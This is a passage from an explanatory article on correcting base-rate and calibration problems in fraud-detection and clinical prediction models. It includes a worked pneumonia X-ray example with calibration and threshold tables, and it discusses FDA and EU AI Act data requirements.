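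A compromise is to check suspicious cases more often while giving every other case some chance of being checked. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compared two ways for an insurer to choose which claims to investigate. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In simulations, a model trained on claims chosen this way could fail to learn the true relation between a claim's features and fraud, however many investigations it learned from. The model did learn it when the insurer drew claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works. The insurer also misses some fraud it could easily have caught, in exchange for better predictions later.

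Better measures of the outcome can also help. Lum and Isaac used a health survey to get an estimate of drug use that did not depend on patrols. A hospital could test every patient with certain symptoms for a month, and a welfare office could have two investigators label the same cases independently. Training only on people who were tested is a weaker solution. Chang and colleagues note that it may discard most of the data and produce a model that doesn't apply to untested patients. Removing race from the inputs isn't enough either, if other features are correlated with it.

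Reweighting data to match the recorded rates cannot solve the problem, because those rates are wrong. If the office in the first example enters its recorded rates of 4% and 2% into the correction formula, the corrected predictions will average 4% and 2%. Estimating the base rate from the model's scores doesn't help either, because developers would measure the model's sensitivity and false positive rate on the same faulty labels.

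Another correction is to weight each recorded case by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If an insurer investigates a certain kind of claim 2% of the time, it can count each fraud it finds there as 50. The repair by Ensign and colleagues uses this method. It requires a known, nonzero chance of a check for every kind of case. The checks must also be equally good everywhere. If officers in one area overlook half of the crimes in front of them, the weighted data will still show half the true rate there.

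## Diagnosing and correcting a base-rate problem in practice

A hospital or company can check a model for a base-rate problem in five steps:

1. Find out how the developers sampled the training data.
2. Write down the base rate expected in deployment and the source of that figure.
3. Compare the model's average predicted risk with the observed rate in a small local sample that has reliable labels.
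4. Check the calibration curve, which compares predicted and observed rates at each level of risk.
5. Decide whether only the class frequencies have changed.

The threshold comes last, because it is easiest to set once the probabilities are right. Suppose a hospital buys a program that scores emergency chest X-rays for pneumonia so that radiologists can read the most worrying ones first.

The developer's documents state that the training data contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without pneumonia, so the training base rate was 50%. They also state that the negative X-rays were randomly selected from emergency patients. This matters as much as the ratio because negatives from healthy volunteers would look different from Hill's, and no change in the class frequencies would fix that.

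Hill's records show pneumonia in about 4% of last year's emergency chest X-rays. Discharge records miss some cases, so the hospital writes down an expected range of 3% to 6%. It does this before testing the program because it would be easy to find a base rate that explains any result afterwards. The rate among patients who also had a CT scan would be a poor estimate, since doctors order those scans when they already suspect something.

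### A local sample

Hill draws 2,000 of last year's X-rays at random, and two radiologists read them without seeing the scores. They find pneumonia in 100, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 6%. The program's average score is 24%, so it overestimates the risk almost fivefold.

A sample like this should include any images that the program refuses to score. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for makers of medical devices, warns that a quality filter may discard images because they are difficult, which makes the remaining results look better. Hill's program scored all 2,000 images.

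The gap between 24% and 5% is not enough to identify its cause. Lake, another invented hospital, tests the same program on 2,000 X-rays and gets the same scores and the same number of cases. The program gives only four different scores, which keeps the table short. The third column shows the results of the correction formula for a change in base rate from 50% to 5%.

| Score | X-rays | Corrected probability | Pneumonia at Hill | Pneumonia at Lake |
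|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,529 | 0.6% | 9 (0.6%) | 30 (2.0%) |
| 0.50 | 226 | 5.0% | 11 (4.9%) | 20 (8.8%) |
| 0.80 | 131 | 17.4% | 23 (17.6%) | 22 (16.8%) |
| 0.95 | 114 | 50.0% | 57 (50.0%) | 28 (24.6%) |

At Hill, the corrected probabilities match the observed rates in every row. When the program flags scores of 0.80 and above, its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 8.7%, close to the developer's 80% and 9%. Its AUC is 0.91, the same as the developer reported. Hill can reasonably conclude that only the class frequencies have changed.

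At Lake, the correction would make the average prediction right but leave the individual predictions wrong. It would give patients in the bottom row a 50% risk when only a quarter of them have been diagnosed with pneumonia. A changed base rate cannot explain the 50% sensitivity or the AUC of 0.76.

Lake used diagnoses from patients' records instead of having radiologists read the X-rays again. Its doctors often record pneumonia when a patient has a cough and fever but a clear X-ray, and they record many severe cases as respiratory failure. The program and the records therefore use different definitions of pneumonia. Recalibrating the program on these records would fit it to how the hospital records diagnoses rather than to what the X-rays show.

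### Setting the threshold

Hill considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula given earlier, Hill should flag every X-ray with a corrected probability above 1 in 10, which corresponds to 0.68 on the program's own scale. The table shows a check of this threshold against the 2,000 labelled X-rays, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed case as 9.

| Scores flagged | True cases flagged | False alarms | Cases missed | Total cost |
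|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 57 | 57 | 43 | 444 |
| 0.80 and above | 80 | 165 | 20 | 345 |
| 0.50 and above | 91 | 380 | 9 | 461 |
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 |

With the new threshold, one flag in three is correct. With the program's original threshold of 0.50, it would be one in five.

Hill can choose a threshold without knowing the base rate exactly, because flagging scores of 0.80 and above is best for any base rate between 2.7% and 10%. If the pneumonia rate fell below 2.7%, Hill should flag only scores of 0.95. If it rose above 10% in a bad winter, Hill should also flag scores of 0.50.

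### Looking for the cause before recalibrating

Swaminathan and colleagues use the term reflexive recalibration for adjusting a miscalibrated model without asking why it is wrong. One of their examples is the Framingham model of heart disease, which was developed on a mainly white population and overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's incidence and average risk factors with figures from other populations, but did not discuss why it was wrong for these groups. Swaminathan and colleagues object that changing the intercept for such a group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which needs a strong causal justification.

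An investigation of a prostate cancer calculator that underestimated risk in later groups of patients found that doctors had switched from taking six tissue samples per biopsy to taking twelve, and that pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. A recorded family history was also a stronger warning sign in ordinary clinics than in the trial behind the calculator. The trial asked every participant about family history, so a distant relative's harmless cancer in old age counted, while clinics tended to record only striking cases, such as a close relative with an aggressive cancer at a young age. A new intercept might make up for the extra tissue samples, but it would leave the weight on family history too low.

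In other cases the base rate did change, but the right correction depends on why. A model of chronic heart and metabolic disease overestimated risk in a later Australian study, partly because more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. If the drugs lower risk mainly in people with high cholesterol or blood pressure, applying the same constant to everyone would be the wrong correction. The study also defined cardiovascular disease differently.

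Swaminathan and colleagues also quote one group's opposing advice, which is to consider updating a model whenever its predictions prove poorly calibrated. Investigating the cause takes expertise and data that a small hospital may lack, and in the meantime its doctors would be reading risk estimates that are too high or too low. A sensible compromise is to apply a provisional correction, keep the original scores, and continue looking for the cause. Swaminathan and colleagues do not reject recalibration, and they accept that even a partial explanation helps.

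The table matches common findings to remedies.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Only the class frequencies differ | Adjust the intercept, or reweight the classes if the developer is retraining the model anyway |
| Predictions are too extreme or too cautious, but the ranking is good | Recalibrate the whole curve on local labels |
| The probabilities are right, but there are too many or too few flags | Set a new threshold |
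| The records define the outcome differently | Relabel the sample under one definition and repeat the checks |
| A predictor has a different effect, or the ranking is poor | Collect new data and retrain |
| The best threshold is no better than flagging everyone or no one | Withdraw the model |

Reweighting works only if the weights reproduce the deployment base rate. Giving both classes equal total weight, a common setting in machine learning software, has the same effect as balancing the data and creates the problem that Hill had to correct.

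Withdrawing a model can be right even when an easier fix, such as raising its threshold, is available. Amsterdam's welfare fraud model hardly improved investigators' success rate, so a higher threshold might only have reduced the number of flags without making them more accurate.

### How many local labels a check needs

The number of true cases in a sample matters more than the number of labels. At a base rate of 5%, a sample of 500 contains about 25 true cases and gives an estimate of the base rate to within about 1.9 percentage points. A sample of 2,000 narrows that to within 1 point, and a sample of 8,000 to within half a point. At a base rate of 0.5%, finding 100 true cases takes about 20,000 labels.

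How much precision is needed depends on the decision. With 500 X-rays, Hill would have had a confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. The best threshold is the same anywhere in that range, so the smaller sample would have been enough to choose it. The calibration curve needs more data. A sample of 500 would contain only about 28 X-rays with a score of 0.95, and if half of them showed pneumonia, the confidence interval would run from 31% to 69%. That would rule out a rate like Lake's 25%, but not 35%.

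For the same reason, a small sample can support only a small correction. Changing the intercept requires estimating one number, whereas refitting the model requires estimating a coefficient for every feature. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a comparison of updating methods that found small updates, such as a new intercept, preferable to re-estimating every coefficient. The thyroid cancer model described earlier had fewer than 20 events in each test group. That is too few to refit the model, because the observed event rate is uncertain by about half its value in either direction.

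Hill could cut the number of readings from 2,000 to about 420 by reading all 245 X-rays with scores of 0.80 or more and a random tenth of the others, then counting each case in that tenth as ten. This would measure the positive predictive value just as well but give a poor estimate of missed cases. The tenth would contain only about two of the 20 missed cases, so the estimate could easily come out at 0 or 40.

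Collecting labels everywhere can also be impractical. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate study of a sepsis model in each would cost too much. They argue that knowing a cause, such as a different way of recording family history, is more useful because the knowledge applies to every hospital where that cause occurs. Until someone identifies the cause, though, hospitals need local figures, as the very different thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model showed.

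### How often to repeat it

The German hospital records described earlier suggest that no single timetable for checks suits every hospital. Over three years, sepsis alerts became much more frequent at the community hospital but hardly changed at the heart centre. Checking every three years would have been too late for the community hospital, and checking monthly would have wasted effort at the heart centre.

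It takes less work to watch a figure that needs no labels, such as the share of X-rays flagged, and collect labels only when it changes by more than chance would explain. Hill's program normally flags about 12% of X-rays. With 2,000 X-rays a month, chance alone would keep the share within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure in 19 months out of 20. If the share rose to 15%, the likely explanation would be either that pneumonia had become more common, at about 9%, or that the false positive rate had risen to nearly 12%, perhaps because of a new scanner. Radiologists could tell which by reading 100 flagged X-rays. They would find about 47 cases of pneumonia if it had become more common and about 27 if the false positive rate had risen.

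Some changes justify a new check even if the system still flags the same share of cases. These include a new scanner, a new definition of the disease, and a decision to test a different group of patients.

In the United States, repeatedly recalibrating a medical device can also require regulatory approval. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes final FDA guidance from August 2025 on change control plans, in which a manufacturer lists future updates and the steps for testing them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The plan could include a yearly recalibration for each hospital if it specifies the data and the tests.

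### Why accuracy and AUC are poor guides

Accuracy would have misled Hill. With the best threshold, the program is 90.8% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* criticises accuracy because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad and applies only to the mix of cases in the test set.

The AUC does not depend on that mix, but it ignores calibration, as explained earlier, and it has a less obvious fault. The paper proves that a calibrated model's AUC can be read as its accuracy averaged over many base rates, with the model's own scores determining how much each base rate counts. Two models tested on the same patients are therefore judged with different weightings of the base rates, and both weightings may be wrong for the hospital that is choosing between them.

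A standard alternative, the log score, penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It takes calibration into account, but it amounts to an average over all base rates. Those between one in a million and one in 100,000 get roughly as much weight as those between 1% and 10%, though few clinics need a model that works across such a wide range.

The paper proposes averaging only over base rates that the user considers plausible. The user states a lower bound, an upper bound and a threshold c that reflects the costs of the two errors. At each base rate in the range, the method corrects the model's scores, applies the threshold and calculates

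net benefit = share of cases correctly flagged + c/(1 − c) × share of cases correctly passed

It then averages the results evenly over the log-odds of the base rate. If base rates range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls on those below one in 1,000. The paper calls this average the bounded DCA log score, named after decision curve analysis, an established method that plots net benefit at different thresholds. A formula gives the average directly, so nobody has to repeat the calculation for each base rate.

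With Hill's threshold of 0.10 and base rates from 3% to 10%, using the program instead of never flagging anyone is worth about 38 correctly identified patients per 1,000 X-rays. With Lake's labels, it is worth about 19. These figures can be compared with the cost of running the program, unlike a drop in AUC from 0.91 to 0.76.

The paper also applies its method to a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. The score was badly miscalibrated for African American patients, although its AUC was higher for them than for Caucasian patients. The method expressed the differences in AUC and calibration in the same units. The data included too few deaths among African American patients to show whether this holds more widely.

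Decision curve analysts have generally avoided reducing their curves to one number. When neither of two models is better at every threshold, the choice between them depends on the threshold, and an average can hide this. The same objection applies to an average over base rates. A hospital that knows its base rate is close to 5% should look at the result for 5%. The average is most useful to a developer who sells to many hospitals and has to choose one model for all of them.

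The method also assumes label shift, so it would not suit most prognostic models, and it needs a base rate to correct the scores once the model is in use. The bounds are a matter of judgement, so a vendor could choose a range that favours its product. If the costs are uncertain too, the formula becomes much harder to calculate and interpret.

### What a validation report should contain

A hospital elsewhere can work out what to expect from a model if the validation report contains the following:

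- the class frequencies in the training and test data, and how the developers selected the cases
- the definition of the outcome and who applied it
- the sensitivity and false positive rate at every threshold on offer, with confidence intervals
- predictive values over a range of base rates
- a calibration curve, and the base rate that the probabilities assume
- the number of cases that the program declined to score.

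The FDA's draft guidance includes a model summary for an invented heart condition, Disease X, that meets much of this standard. The test set contained 25,000 patients, 20% of whom had the disease. The sensitivity was 84%, the false positive rate 17% and the positive predictive value 55%. The summary also includes counts. If the base rate in use is also 20%, the device would correctly flag 168 of 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 136.

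That last assumption is doubtful. Every patient in the test had an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and then an ultrasound scan of the heart within 30 days. Doctors often order such a scan because they suspect a heart problem, so the disease is probably rarer among all the patients who might be screened than among those in the test. The table shows how much this would matter if the error rates stayed the same.

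| Base rate | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true finding | Passed patients without the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0.8 | 95.4% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.8 | 97.9% |
| 5% | 21% | 3.8 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 20 | 99.8% |

One of the study's two criteria for success was that the lower end of the confidence interval for positive predictive value be at least 50%. With these error rates, the predictive value is below 50% when the base rate is below about 17%. Whether the device passes therefore depends partly on the proportion of sick patients the developer recruits. A fairer test would set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate, and would include a predictive value calculated for the population that will use the device.

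### What the FDA asks for

The guidance recommends that manufacturers describe the positive and negative cases in their data and explain how they chose any thresholds, as well as any calibration of the model's output. It suggests that three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for clinical testing. A company that validates its device on foreign data should explain how the foreign population compares with the American one, including in prevalence.

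The guidance lists predictive values among several possible measures for the label that users see. It does not recommend reporting the base rate behind them or results at other base rates, although a careful reader could work these out from a table of true and false positives. It also does not recommend that manufacturers tell hospitals how to adjust the probabilities, but it does recommend instructions on when to choose a different threshold if the device allows it.

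None of this guidance is binding. It has been a draft since January 2025, and even the final version will contain recommendations that companies can meet in other ways. The FDA previously gave it second-tier priority on a list of planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

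### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will have the force of law, but it is less specific. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and have "the appropriate statistical properties" for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires.

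Article 10 does not mention base rates, prevalence or calibration. A large unexplained gap between the test data and the setting of use would be hard to reconcile with it, but the article sets no limit on the gap and does not require developers to correct for one. It is also unclear whether the article permits deliberate balancing. A training set in which half the X-rays show pneumonia does not represent emergency patients. However, developers may meet the article's requirements with a combination of data sets, so a developer could argue that a representative test set makes up for a balanced training set.

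Two other provisions deal with faulty records. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, which should expose a model that predicts investigations instead of the fraud its users want to know about. They must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the policing feedback loops described earlier.

The European Parliament announced in June that its members had approved measures to simplify compliance with the AI Act while keeping its main provisions (*AI Act*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers of stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than the original Act allowed, and that developers of other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The data requirements still apply, but a hospital or welfare office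 that buys a system before its deadline cannot assume that the developer has met them.

Rules for generative AI in medicine are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use it, and Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance during the 2027 fiscal year. For a device built on a general language model, the first of the five steps may be impossible, because nobody has counted the cases in the model's training text. The buyer would then have to rely on the local sample.
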